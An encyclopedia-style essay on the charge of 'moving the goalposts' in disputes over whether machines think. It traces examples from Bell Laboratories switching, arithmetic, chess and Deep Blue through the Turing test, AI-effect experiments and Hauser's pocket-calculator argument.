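# Evasive redefinition in disputes over whether machines calculate, think or understand

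## What the charge of evasive redefinition says

Evasive redefinition is the practice of changing the requirements for a mental word such as "thinking" after a machine has met the old ones, solely to keep the machine excluded. People who hold that machines can calculate, think or understand have accused their opponents of it since at least 1960, usually calling it moving the goalposts. The accusation is sometimes fair, but a critic can also change a standard because a machine's success has shown that it was a bad one, and it takes some work to tell the two cases apart. Defenders of machine minds are accused of the opposite, lowering the standard until some machine meets it.

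An early, plain example comes from the telephone exchange. Meszar (1953), who directed the development of switching systems at Bell Laboratories, asked readers of the laboratories' magazine to picture an operator who is asked for extension 752, tests the line, finds it busy and refuses the connection. Meszar said that she had certainly used her head, and that her supervisor would agree. Yet testing for a busy line and acting on the result was also one of the simplest things an automatic switch did.

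His billing example is harder. A call runs from 58.6 minutes past two until 25.8 minutes past three, which is 27.2 minutes. The company forgives about six seconds and charges three units for the first five minutes and one unit for each further two minutes. The remaining 22.1 minutes rounds up to twelve more units, so a clerk bills fifteen. Meszar thought few people would deny that the clerk had done some thinking, and an automatic accounting machine arrived at the same bill.

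### The argument and the two ways to resist it

Behind the operator and the clerk stands a short argument, and most of the later disputes reuse it with a different X:

(1) Doing X is thinking.
(2) This machine does X.
(3) So this machine thinks.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. *Task denial* rejects (1) on the grounds that the task never required thought, whoever performs it. *Performance denial* accepts that the task requires thought but rejects (2) on the grounds that the machine only appears to perform the task.

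Meszar considered both responses. He tested performance denial by asking whether switching circuits were like costume jewellery, a superficial imitation that fails under inspection. He decided that they were more like factory-grown crystals, which he said were better and cheaper than mined ones. He therefore chose the other response and denied that the clerk had been thinking at all. He argued that much of what people do with their heads is recalling stored facts and applying fixed rules to them. He was willing to call long multiplication mental effort, but not thinking, because a thousand people given the same problem would all go through the same steps to an answer that the problem already contained.

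Neither denial is a fallacy in itself. Someone who is more certain that a switchboard does not think than that a busy-test takes thought can reasonably give up the claim about busy-tests. People often revise a premise when it leads to a conclusion they can't believe. Performance denial can also be reasonable. For example, we can correctly deny that a gramophone playing a recorded speech is arguing, even though it produces every sentence of the speaker's argument.

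The plausibility of each premise depends on how one describes X. On a thin description ("produces the correct bill"), the machine obviously does X, but it is doubtful that doing X is thinking. On a rich one ("works out what the customer owes"), premise (1) looks safe, but a critic can ask whether the machine works anything out. The philosopher Larry Hauser, who made an argument of this form about the pocket calculator, had to defend (2) for that reason. An argument that uses the thin description to support (2) and the rich one to support (1) proves nothing, and neither does a reply that switches between them.

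### Meszar's rule and Armer's moving lower bound

Meszar's account of rule-following would, on its own, be an ordinary, contestable theory of thinking. But he also suggested that perhaps the most flexible concept is that "any mental process which can be adequately reproduced ...". He listed as advantages that this rule spares everyone from defining thinking, is easy to apply, and leaves room for future machines that predict the weather or translate languages.

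The clerk and the accounting machine both fail the rule-following test. Under the flexible rule, however, whether the operator thinks depends on what Bell Laboratories has built. She counts as thinking when she hunts for a free line, but only until the engineers install a switch that does the same, even though neither she nor her work has changed. The rule also makes "machines cannot think" true by definition, so the claim no longer conveys any information about machines.

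Seven years later Paul Armer, who worked on computing at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, quoted this remark in the paper *Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines* (1960; reprinted in the magazine *Datamation* in 1963). In context, the remark is an open recommendation meant to conciliate, though it reads like an unguarded confession when quoted alone. Meszar wanted his readers to accept that automatic systems could do much of the brain's work, and he thought they would accept this more readily if they did not also have to say that the systems thought. He stated the dilemma explicitly: admit the possibility of mechanized thinking, or keep shrinking the concept of thinking. He openly chose to shrink the concept, which may be a bad choice.

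Armer added an explanation of why the shrinking is so easy. He treated intelligence as a continuum with many dimensions, so a machine may be far along in arithmetic, midway in draughts and nowhere in conversation. If that is right, "Is it intelligent?" has no answer until someone picks a lower bound for what counts as intelligent. A critic can set that bound just above what the best machine does today, then raise it next year. Armer concluded that people should set milestones in advance.

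The analysis shows that critics can evade in this way, but it does not show that any particular critic has. An enthusiast is equally free to set the lower bound just below today's best machine. The analysis also assumes that calculators fall somewhere on the scale of thinking, which many critics would reject. Someone who believes that thought requires consciousness, for example, would say that a calculator is not on the scale at all, and so can exclude it without moving the lower bound.

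### What the accuser has to show

The charge has four parts: a critic accepted a standard, a machine met it, the critic then changed the standard, and the critic's only reason for the change was to exclude the machine. The charge is correct only if all four are true, and popular versions often establish only one or two.

Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* opens with an exchange from November 2025, in which the journalist Deni Ellis Béchard asked a friend when AI would achieve humanlike intelligence and the friend said that it already had. The friend argued that most people in 1995 would have called the intelligence of today's systems humanlike, if not superhuman, but that people have raised the standard with every improvement. Béchard also cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who has argued that people downgrade each ability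 once it is mechanised to preserve humanity's distinction.

This is persuasive as a description of a mood but rather thin as evidence for the charge. A guess about what people in 1995 would have said is not a record of any standard they accepted, and their first impressions of an unfamiliar machine are a poor guide to what they would conclude after using it for a month. The word "we" is also a problem, because if one critic demanded good chess in 1970 and a different critic demanded good conversation in 1990, nobody has changed a standard. Béchard only half agrees with his friend. He thinks that something is still missing and that "our grasp of intelligence has grown significantly", which amounts to saying that at least some of the shift in standards was learning.

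The motive clause is the hardest to prove, because few people say that they are redefining a word to keep machines out. Meszar comes close, which makes his article especially useful. An accuser usually has to argue indirectly, by showing that there is no other good reason for the new requirement.

Several related ideas resemble this charge but are weaker claims. One is the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once machines have it. The historian Pamela McCorduck described it in *Machines Who Think*, and a saying attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler defines AI as whatever hasn't been done yet. This psychological and social pattern can arise without bad faith. For example, once programs that read printed text had become reliable, companies sold them as ordinary office software and customers stopped thinking of them as AI, without anyone needing to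 revise a definition of intelligence. Evidence for the AI effect therefore shows that standards drift, but not whether a particular critic moved one on purpose.

Antony Flew, a British philosopher, named the "no true Scotsman" move in the 1970s. A man declares that no Scotsman would do some dreadful thing, learns of one who has, and replies that no *true* Scotsman would. He has rescued his generalisation by quietly changing what "Scotsman" means. Someone who says "No machine can think" and then "that isn't true thinking" argues in the same way, and evasive redefinition is often a case of Flew's move. But Flew's label only describes how someone protects a claim from a counterexample, whereas the charge about machines also requires that the critic had accepted the standard before the machine met it.

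Persuasive definition is an older and wider notion, from a 1938 article by the American philosopher Charles Stevenson. A persuasive definition gives a familiar word a new descriptive meaning while keeping its emotional force, in order to change what people admire or care about. It is usually marked by words like "real" and "true". Stevenson's example was a speaker who tells people that the real meaning of "culture" is imaginative sensitivity, hoping they will give sensitivity the respect they had given to wide reading. "Thinking" and "intelligence" are also highly respected terms, so both sides can gain by redefining them. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains about such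 redefinitions, which replace a claim about general cognitive ability with one about economic output or benchmark scores. If he is right, the defenders have changed what the phrase means while keeping its prestige.

A definition can also exclude machines from the start. Arnold (2026), in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, interviewed the philosopher Tim Crane and summarised one premise of his position: having a mind requires being an organism with a point of view. Someone who held that view before the machines arrived has not changed their definition if they still deny that a machine has a mind after it passes an examination. The definition may be false, or may assume what it ought to prove, and a defender of machine thought should make those objections instead of alleging evasive redefinition. Meszar tried a similar exclusion before he reached his flexible rule. He wrote that a switching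 system is steel, copper, glass and other dead material, whose properties do not remotely resemble the ability to think, but he immediately admitted that this answer was arbitrary.

### Some notions from the philosophy of mind

Critics who give reasons for a new requirement tend to draw on a few ideas. One is *intentionality*, the property of being about something, as a belief about dogs is about dogs. (It has no special connection with intending to do things.) A road sign is about the town ahead only because people use and interpret it that way, and philosophers call this *derived intentionality*. A critic might grant that a calculator displays "12" but say that the display means twelve only to the person reading it. This is a performance denial based on derived intentionality.

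The sense of *consciousness* that matters in these disputes is subjective experience, such as what it is like to taste coffee or be in pain. Whether thinking requires it is also disputed. People solve problems without much awareness of how they do it, yet many find it odd to say that something with no experience at all has thoughts.

*Functionalism* is the theory that a state is mental because of its causal role. Pain, on this view, is the state that injury typically causes and that typically leads to wincing and to wanting it to stop. Anything that fills the role counts, even if it is made of silicon, so functionalism allows for machine minds in principle. But the role includes relations among inner states as well as outward behaviour, so a functionalist can still deny that a machine thinks if it reaches all the right answers in the wrong way.

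People most often apply these ideas to actual machines through the *Turing test*. Alan Turing, the British mathematician, proposed it in 1950 because he thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss as it stood. An interrogator puts written questions to two hidden parties, a person and a machine. The machine tries to pass for the person, while the person tries to help the interrogator tell which is which. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of a correct identification after five minutes. Descartes had relied on a related idea three centuries earlier. He thought it inconceivable that a machine could give a meaningful answer to whatever anyone said to it, and he considered this a very certain way to tell machines from people.

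Conversing well can be treated as a *proxy* for a mental ability, meaning evidence of it, or as a *constitutive criterion*, meaning that conversing well is what having the ability consists in. Ned Block, an American philosopher, described an imaginary machine, since nicknamed Blockhead, that stores a reply for every possible stretch of a conversation and looks up the next one. Block held that it would converse as well as a person but have no intelligence at all. If he is right, conversation cannot be constitutive of intelligence, though it could still be excellent evidence, since nobody could build a Blockhead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a modest interpretation of Turing's own claim, in which surviving such questioning is good grounds for supposing a machine intelligent, but a machine that fails may be intelligent anyway.

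A critic who always regarded the Turing test as a proxy for intelligence can consistently discard it on learning that something unintelligent can pass, but a critic who had said that passing constitutes intelligence has more to explain. Machines have since passed versions of the test, and in September 2026 The Skeptic's *The Turing test is no longer fit for purpose* called in its headline for a new benchmark. Whether such a demand is evasive depends on what the person making it had believed the old benchmark showed.

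Most of the machines now in dispute are *language models*. A language model is a neural network, a large web of adjustable numerical connections, that engineers train to predict text. In each of an enormous number of training steps, the network receives a passage and assigns probabilities to what comes next, and its connections are adjusted to make the actual continuation more probable. Developers then usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT and Claude are built on such models. Both denials are easy to make about them. A critic can say that writing a good essay turned out to need only prediction, or that it needs understanding and the model merely predicts what someone with understanding would have written.

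### The charge in September 2026

OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said that people looking back would probably date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The model's headline score at launch was 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently a system learns to navigate unfamiliar puzzle environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 per cent with the neutral software set-up that the test's organisers give to every model. The organisers praised the model but added that even a saturated benchmark would not prove AGI. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, wrote on launch day that the model was impressive and apparently a genuine advance, but that the result did not prove AGI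 despite the name of the test.

This invites the charge of moving the goalposts, but to support it an accuser would have to show that the organisers or Marcus once treated a top score as sufficient for AGI. A benchmark's name is weak evidence of what its makers believed.

A column from the following week fits the pattern better. In *Money for nothing*, written with the help of the language model Claude Opus 4.8, Buck (2026) says he will "concede the point entirely" that Astra is intelligent if intelligence means comprehension and problem-solving. He then describes a toddler who escapes from a high chair when the vegetables arrive. For Buck, this is intelligence in the world, because the child chose a goal, made a plan and carried it out against larger opponents. He concludes that a mind that cannot want or refuse is only "general labour".

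Buck concedes that the old requirement has been met, then adds a new one a few lines later. Three parts of the charge are close to satisfied, although his hedge "if intelligence means" leaves it unclear whether he ever accepted the old standard. His motive is harder to make out, because he has a reason that concerns human beings. He thinks IQ tests already overrated people who are brilliant on paper and hopeless elsewhere, and he would presumably have said so even if nobody had built Astra. He also accuses the other side of the reverse offence, suggesting that the bar for general intelligence "simply came down to meet the general public halfway".

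## Denying that the task takes thought: arithmetic and chess

People once admired arithmetic as intellectual work. Much of its demotion to a task that takes no thought happened before machines could do it, so that part cannot have been an attempt to keep machines out. In the usual account of task denial, which starts with arithmetic, people denied that it had ever taken thought only after engineers built machines that could do it. That order of events would make arithmetic the first case of the AI effect and perhaps of evasive redefinition.

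### How arithmetic lost its standing

Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that reason is "nothing but reckoning", and he meant it fairly literally. In *De Corpore*, a few years later, he described someone who sees a distant shape and takes it for a body, then notices that it is alive, then that it reasons, and adds these ideas together to form the idea of a human being. Anyone who believed this had reason to take an adding machine seriously, although adding numerals falls short of adding ideas.

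Blaise Pascal had already built a calculating machine, which he began in 1642 to help his father with tax calculations. His sister Gilberte later wrote that he had reduced to a machine a science that lies wholly in the mind. Pascal was more careful. In a note in his *Pensées*, he grants that the arithmetical machine produces effects closer to thought than anything animals do, but adds that, unlike animals, it does nothing to suggest that it has a will. He pointed to the machine's lack of a will without denying that arithmetic takes thought, so his argument isn't task denial.

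People also looked down on doing sums, though more because of rank than because of machines. Leibniz, who designed a machine that could multiply, complained in 1685 that excellent men were losing hours like slaves over calculations that they could hand to anybody if they had machines. He objected that calculation wasted a good mind, which is different from saying that it took no thought.

Calculating machines changed very little for two centuries. In *Reckoning with Matter* (2016), the historian Matthew L. Jones follows the attempts to build them from Pascal to Charles Babbage and shows how hard it was to turn a design into a working device. Carrying was especially difficult, since turning 999 into 1000 means moving several wheels at once. Regular commercial production of a calculating machine, the French arithmometer, began only in the 1850s.

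The division of labour did more to make arithmetic seem like work that takes no thought. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony had to produce enormous new tables of logarithms and trigonometric functions, and organised the work like the pin factory in Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations*. A handful of eminent mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight competent calculators turned these into starting values and instructions. Sixty to eighty workers then filled in the tables using only addition and subtraction.

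The method of differences made this possible. Take the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16. The gaps between them are 3, 5 and 7, and the gaps between those gaps are always 2. To get the next square, add 2 to 7, which makes 9, and add 9 to 16, which makes 25. A worker can extend the table indefinitely this way without knowing what a square is. Logarithms don't follow such a pattern exactly, but over a short stretch a formula that does can approximate them closely enough. Babbage later reported that nine-tenths of the workers in the bottom group knew no arithmetic beyond adding and subtracting, and that they usually made fewer mistakes than those who knew more.

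Lorraine Daston, a historian of science, argued in "Enlightenment Calculations" (1994) that calculation lost its association with high intelligence in about this period, when it became work for people of low standing. Babbage's words fit her account. In 1822, he told the chemist Humphry Davy that he wanted a machine to replace "one of the lowest operations of human intellect". He already ranked calculation this low when he had only a small model of his first engine, and he never completed the full version.

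Babbage still called arithmetic an operation of the intellect, and a decade later he wrote about de Prony's workshop under the heading of *mental* labour. Lowering a task's rank is different from denying that it takes thought. Machines do seem to have helped with the next stage. Schopenhauer wrote in 1851 that arithmetic must be the basest mental activity because it is the only one that a machine can perform. A century later Meszar called long multiplication mental effort but refused to call it thinking. So arithmetic lost most of its prestige before the machines, through cheap human labour, and the machines then gave people a new argument for an opinion that many already held.

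Neither form of the argument was very good. De Prony's workshop showed that someone can extend a table without understanding it, but not that the people who added seven-figure numbers all day did so without thinking. Concluding that a task takes no thought because badly paid people can do it means assuming that badly paid people don't think, which is rather insulting. The mathematicians and whoever drew up the sheets had also done some of the thinking for them.

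### Shannon's dilemma

By the 1940s, few people were likely to be surprised that a machine could add. When Lord Mountbatten announced the "electronic brain" to British radio engineers in October 1946, he said the new machines would exercise "hitherto human prerogatives of choice and judgement". Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, recounts how newspapers around the world reported the speech, and how the computing pioneer Douglas Hartree wrote to *The Times* within days to say the term "electronic brain" credited the machines with abilities they lacked. The argument had moved from arithmetic to judgement, and chess was a convenient example to argue about.

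The mathematician Claude Shannon, who worked at Bell Laboratories, as Meszar did, observed in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) that people generally thought skilful chess required thinking. A machine that played it well would therefore force them either to admit that mechanized thinking was possible or to "further restrict our concept of 'thinking'". Shannon wrote "further", so he evidently believed that people had already narrowed the concept. Meszar restated Shannon's dilemma three years later and chose to restrict the concept.

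Chess is harder to dismiss as a task that takes no thought than long multiplication, in which everyone follows the same steps to the same answer. Shannon pointed out that a chess program would need general principles, a good deal of trial and error and "something of the nature of judgement", and that its moves would be better or worse instead of simply right or wrong.

A machine cannot avoid judgement by working everything out. Shannon assumed about thirty legal moves in a typical position and a game of forty moves a side, which gives roughly 10^120 possible continuations. At one per microsecond, the machine would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. A dictionary listing the best move for every position would need about 10^43 entries. (That would be a chess-playing Blockhead.)

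Shannon's alternative was to look a few moves ahead and score the positions found there. His illustrative formula gives each side 200 points for its king, 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It subtracts half a point for every doubled, backward or isolated pawn and adds a tenth of a point for every legal move available. The score is White's total minus Black's.

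The program calculates as if Black will always choose the reply that is worst for White. In Shannon's small example, White has three possible moves, which lead to scores of +1, −7 and −6 after Black's best replies, so White plays the first. To look further ahead, the program keeps alternating between the best move for White and the reply that is worst for White.

De Prony's bottom group could have done every step here, given the sheets and enough time. Someone who thinks that good chess takes thought but adding doesn't has to explain how a very large number of additions can produce good chess.

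Some critics did not face the dilemma, because they had not accepted chess as a test. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) reports that Turing was content with chess as a first test for machine intelligence until the second half of 1949, when the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi raised their objections. Turing's critics dismissed chess as rule-bound and demanded mastery of human language. No computer was playing chess at the time. Jefferson and Polanyi may have been wrong about chess, but they could have denied that a computer that beat the world champion was thinking without changing their position.

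I think they were at least partly wrong. The rules of chess determine which moves are legal, but not which legal move is good. Explicit rules for satisfactory play can be written for some positions. Shannon mentions that in 1914 the Spanish engineer Torres y Quevedo built a machine that could force checkmate with a king and rook against a lone king. That ending has such rules, but nobody had them for the middle of the game.

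### Hofstadter and Deep Blue

Hofstadter is a better test of the charge because he published a prediction. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) he asked whether a chess program would ever be able to beat anyone. He thought any such program would have general intelligence and be as temperamental as a person. If invited to play, it might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

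In February 1996 IBM's computer Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but lost the match. Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, because "you can bypass deep thinking in playing chess", just as you can fly without flapping your wings.

Hofstadter denied less than Meszar, who had been willing to say that the billing clerk wasn't thinking either. Hofstadter accepted that Kasparov thinks when he plays and denied only that strong chess *requires* thought. If he is right, playing chess may involve thinking for one player and not for another, and premise (1) of the argument for machine thought fails even if human chess players do think.

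Hofstadter had a reason to stop treating great chess as a sign of general intelligence that did not depend on wanting to exclude machines. He had predicted that other abilities would come with strong chess, but Deep Blue played strong chess and could not discuss poetry. This refuted the assumption that had made chess a good proxy. The charge of evasion rests mostly on the fact that he dropped the proxy when a machine was close to playing great chess. He could instead have concluded that Deep Blue thought about chess and nothing else, which the games alone don't rule out.

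Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ games to 2½, using specialised chips that let it examine about 200 million positions a second. The computer scientist Drew McDermott then wrote in the *New York Times* that denying that Deep Blue really thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane really flies because it doesn't flap its wings. Hofstadter used the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. He likened thinking to flapping, which is only one way to fly, whereas McDermott likened it to flying itself. The comparison doesn't settle which of them is right, because English speakers already use "fly" for both birds and aeroplanes, while the two men disagree about whether "think" should apply to both people and machines.

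John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, was unimpressed by Deep Blue, even though he is the usual source for the complaint that as soon as something works, no one calls it AI any more. Reviewing a book about computer chess for *Science* in 1997, he recalled a remark that chess was the fruit fly of artificial intelligence, the simple organism on which researchers could learn the principles. He said that the field had behaved like geneticists who spent the century breeding fruit flies to race, which would have produced some science but mainly very fast flies.

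McCarthy later wrote that chess programs use limited intellectual mechanisms compared with a human player, "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding". He was criticising how the programs played, without denying that chess takes thought. His complaint about the AI effect is consistent with his lack of enthusiasm for Deep Blue. He had hoped that computer chess would teach people how thinking works, and he thought Deep Blue taught them rather little about that. He had stated this hope publicly long before the match, so it is hard to call it a new requirement.

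### How explanation removes the appearance of thought

Kasparov's reaction changed when he learned how the machine had chosen a move. In the first game of the 1996 match, Deep Blue gave up a pawn in a way that struck him as very human, and he wrote in *Time* that he had sensed a new kind of intelligence across the table. He later discovered that the machine had calculated far enough ahead to recover the pawn, so the move was not a sacrifice. He then asked whether the intelligence of an action depends on who, or what, takes it.

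In 1948 there were hardly any computers to play chess against, so Turing used a "paper machine", a person who follows written rules with pencil and paper. In his experiment a weak chess player exchanges moves with someone in another room and tries to tell whether that person is another weak player or the operator of the paper machine. Turing said he had done a version of this, and that playing such a machine gives a definite feeling of "pitting one's wits against something alive". But he also wrote that we have little temptation to imagine intelligence in something whose behaviour we can explain and predict. One man might find a machine intelligent while another did not, because the other "would have found out the rules of its behaviour".

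Turing returned to the point in *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?*, a discussion with Jefferson, the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite that the BBC Third Programme broadcast in January 1952. He said that once people can follow the chain of causes inside a brain, they stop regarding what it does as thinking and see only "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work" (quoted by Proudfoot). He added that one might be tempted to define thinking as those mental processes that we don't understand.

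Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wrote in "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence" (1961) that "intelligence" seemed to him to denote little more than the performances "which we happen to respect, but do not understand". He compared this to the way a mathematical proof can seem deep until one follows it, and then seem trivial. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told *Wired* in 2002 that each time researchers figure out a piece of intelligence, it stops being magical and people call it just a computation.

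The opposite mistake, crediting a computer with understanding it lacks, is called the ELIZA effect, after a 1966 program in which Joseph Weizenbaum used simple scripted prompts to hold a conversation. Gonçalves calls the AI effect its conceptual dual, and suggests that Turing wanted ordinary people as judges partly because he expected experts to explain intelligence away. That is a plausible reading of the 1948 passage, though it means Turing avoided judges prone to the AI effect by choosing judges prone to the ELIZA effect.

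Proudfoot thinks Turing meant something stronger, that intelligence is a *response-dependent* concept, as colour is on some theories. On such theories, something is red if it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions. Similarly, on her reading of Turing, a computer is intelligent if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted imitation game in the actual world. Requiring the game to take place in the actual world excludes impossibly large lookup tables.

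If Proudfoot is right, an expert who sees only donkey-work has not discovered that the machine lacks intelligence, because the expert is not the relevant judge. I find the comparison with colour strained. A physicist who understands wavelengths still sees a tomato as red, whereas someone who has learned the machine's rules no longer sees intelligence. Anyone defending such an account must explain why we should prefer the judge who knows less. Wanting to avoid bias justifies that preference only if knowing how the machine works really is a bias.

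### A fully explained brain

The inference "We understand how it works, so it is not thinking" applies to brains as well as machines, and Turing's 1952 remark was about the brain. Suppose that neuroscientists one day explain, cell by cell, how Kasparov's brain finds a move. The inference would then imply that Kasparov had not been thinking, even though nothing about him had changed, and the same would follow for the rest of us. That is absurd, so the inference is bad as it stands.

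Finding that Deep Blue runs on mindless additions is no evidence that it doesn't think, because a complete explanation of Kasparov's thinking would also end in mindless steps. An account of thinking whose most basic parts already think leaves thought unexplained. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in the 1970s that a good theory may split an intelligent agent into smaller and stupider agents, so long as the stupidest ones are simple enough for a machine to replace.

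Three replies are worth taking seriously, and none of them rescues the inference in its general form.

Some explanations do remove the appearance of thought. In the nineteenth century, exhibitors toured with a chess-playing automaton that had a human master hidden inside. Edgar Allan Poe guessed this, but for a bad reason. According to Shannon, Poe assumed that a real chess machine would always win, and this one sometimes lost. Anyone who found the master would have been right to stop admiring the machine, but would have learned only that the man was doing the thinking instead. A hidden player or a table of stored answers counts against the claim that a machine thinks, in a way that merely having an explanation of how it works does not.

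Another reply treats thought as a hypothesis to explain good chess moves. On this view, we credited chess players with thinking because we could not see how else anyone would find such moves, and now we can. This is a fair point about evidence, and it entitles the critic to say that good chess no longer shows that a machine thinks. But losing a reason for a belief does not make the belief false, so the critic needs more than this to conclude that the machine does not think. For human players, we also have other evidence of thought, such as what they say about the game afterwards and what else they can do.

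The last reply is that even a complete explanation of the brain would leave out conscious experience, and that Kasparov's play counts as thinking because of that experience. On this view, the machine's lack of experience disqualifies it, and would do so even if nobody knew how the machine worked.

### Do people really do this?

Most of the evidence for the AI effect is anecdotal, and the anecdotes come largely from AI researchers with a grievance. The main experimental work is "The AI Effect" (*Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, 2023), by the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?* (Simmons, 2023) describes how they became curious when a program was beating the world's best Go players and people kept turning the conversation to what it couldn't do.

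Santoro and Monin listed twenty human attributes. They expected people to see ten as shared with AI, including using logic, using language and doing computations, and ten as distinctively human, including having beliefs, humour, morality and relationships. About 200 people rated how capable humans and AI were of each. They rated humans higher on all twenty, but only slightly higher on the shared ones.

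In the main experiment, about 800 people read either "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or an article on the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential each of the twenty attributes is to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who read about trees did. Simmons gives the direction of the difference but not its size. Further studies tested whether the result came from participants treating a non-human thing as human or trying to please the experimenters. The last study found that merely mentioning advances in AI was enough to produce the effect. The five studies had 5,111 participants in total.

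Santoro and Monin predicted that people would also downgrade the attributes that humans share with AI. People didn't, and this is the most important finding for task denial. Participants gave more weight to humour and love, but considered logic as essential to being human as before. In their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin say that pocket calculators made mental algebra irrelevant to showing true intelligence, and compare this with their result. But the shared attributes in their experiments did not become less important.

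Santoro and Monin also asked a different question from the one in dispute. A person could rate relationships as essential to *being human* and still agree that computers *think*. The experiments compared two groups of readers, so they didn't show that anyone had broken a commitment. Santoro and Monin attribute the result to people feeling that their group's distinctiveness is under threat. A more mundane explanation is that reading about AI reminds people of the contrast with machines, so when asked what is essential to humans, they mention what sets humans apart.

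The journalist Fred Hapgood had made a related claim in his *Atlantic* article *Computers Aren't So Smart, After All*. According to a short note on the article, he concluded that a task loses value for people once someone can automate it, however difficult it is. This may well be true, and it would explain a lot about the history of arithmetic. But people can stop admiring or paying for a skill without deciding that it takes no thought.

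Santoro and Monin's participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT became widely known, so their reactions may differ from those of people who now use it every day. Later results are mixed. In *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind*, the developmental psychologist who writes as pilyoung discusses a 2024 experiment in which people exposed to ChatGPT questioned whether the ability to do things and the capacity to feel are unique to the human mind. If they had defensively retreated to feeling, they would have become more convinced that it is uniquely human. Consumer researchers reported in 2025 that people who know less about AI tend to be more receptive to it because what it does seems more magical to them. This is closer to what Turing described, though people can be willing to use a machine without believing that it thinks.

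None of these experiments tests his claim directly. Someone could test it by showing people the same game of chess, explaining to half of them how the player chose its moves, and asking everyone whether the player was thinking. A useful follow-up would be to repeat the experiment with a human player and an equally detailed account of how the player's brain chose the moves.

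## Denying that the machine does the task: the pocket calculator argument

Someone can agree that arithmetic takes thought and still keep calculators out, by denying that calculators do arithmetic. The difficulty is that nearly everyone says they do. Hauser (1993), in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing*, built an argument on this ordinary way of talking. He had first presented it to the American Philosophical Association in April 1991, and he calls his calculator Cal:

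(1) Calculating is thinking.
(2) Cal calculates.
(3) So Cal thinks.

Hauser considers both premises obvious and concludes that our feeling that (3) must be false is mistaken. He suspects that this feeling comes from theory, and perhaps theology, like Descartes's conviction that oysters have no souls. Descartes reasoned that anyone who credited some animals with thought had to credit them all, and that oysters and sponges were too imperfect to think. Hauser thinks people have the same worry about computers, because crediting any computer with a mind seems to require crediting pocket calculators with one too.

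A calculator adds with an electronic circuit. A simple one works in binary, where 3 is 011 and 2 is 010. It goes through the columns from the right, taking the two digits in each column and any carry from the column before. It gives 1 if an odd number of these are 1s, and carries 1 if at least two are. So 011 and 010 give 1 in the first column, 0 with a carry in the second, and 1 in the third, which makes 101, or 5. Hauser relies on the fact that a person could follow the same steps with pencil and paper.

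### The parity demand

Hauser expects his opponents to make a performance denial, saying that people calculate but Cal does so only in a manner of speaking. He asks them what real calculating has that Cal's lacks. Under his *parity demand*, they must apply any standard that excludes Cal to human beings in the same way, because applying it only to machines assumes the conclusion.

He then argues that every proposed standard fails, either because it implies that people don't calculate or because nobody can check whether anyone else meets it.

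The demand is hard to object to. But the argument about consciousness depends on the claim that a standard must be wrong if nobody can check it, which is less clear.

### Consciousness and autonomy

On one view Cal doesn't calculate because there is nothing it is like to be Cal. Hauser replies that none of us can observe how far consciousness extends beyond ourselves. If we went by consciousness when deciding who thinks, we would have to doubt whether our friends do. We have no such doubts, so we must be going by something else. (Turing had given a similar reply in 1950.)

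This confuses what thinking is with how people recognise it. People recognised gold by its colour and weight for thousands of years before anyone knew that gold consists of atoms with 79 protons. Thinking might likewise consist partly in consciousness, even though we recognise it from behaviour. We also have better evidence of consciousness in other people than in calculators, since other people have brains like ours and complain in situations where we would. That evidence isn't conclusive, but it lets a critic include people and exclude Cal without looking inside anyone's mind.

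The parity demand works better against a critic who says there is no such evidence. According to Hauser's *Reaping the Whirlwind* (1993), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad held that nobody has evidence of consciousness beyond private experience, so no behavioural test can make it even probable that something thinks. Harnad nevertheless proposed strengthening the Turing test by examining a robot's senses and movements as well as its conversation. Hauser points out that these positions conflict, because examining more behaviour won't help if behaviour is no evidence at all.

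The critic still needs a reason to think that adding requires consciousness. Most adults are barely aware of how they get from 6 + 9 to 15.

The complaint that computers only do what we tell them is weaker. Hauser asks how anyone knows that people are autonomous. If we know it by introspection, each of us knows it only of himself. Otherwise the critic has to prove that some human acts are free in a demanding sense and that no computer's acts could be. We are much surer that other people think than of any theory of free will, so it would be odd to make their thinking depend on one.

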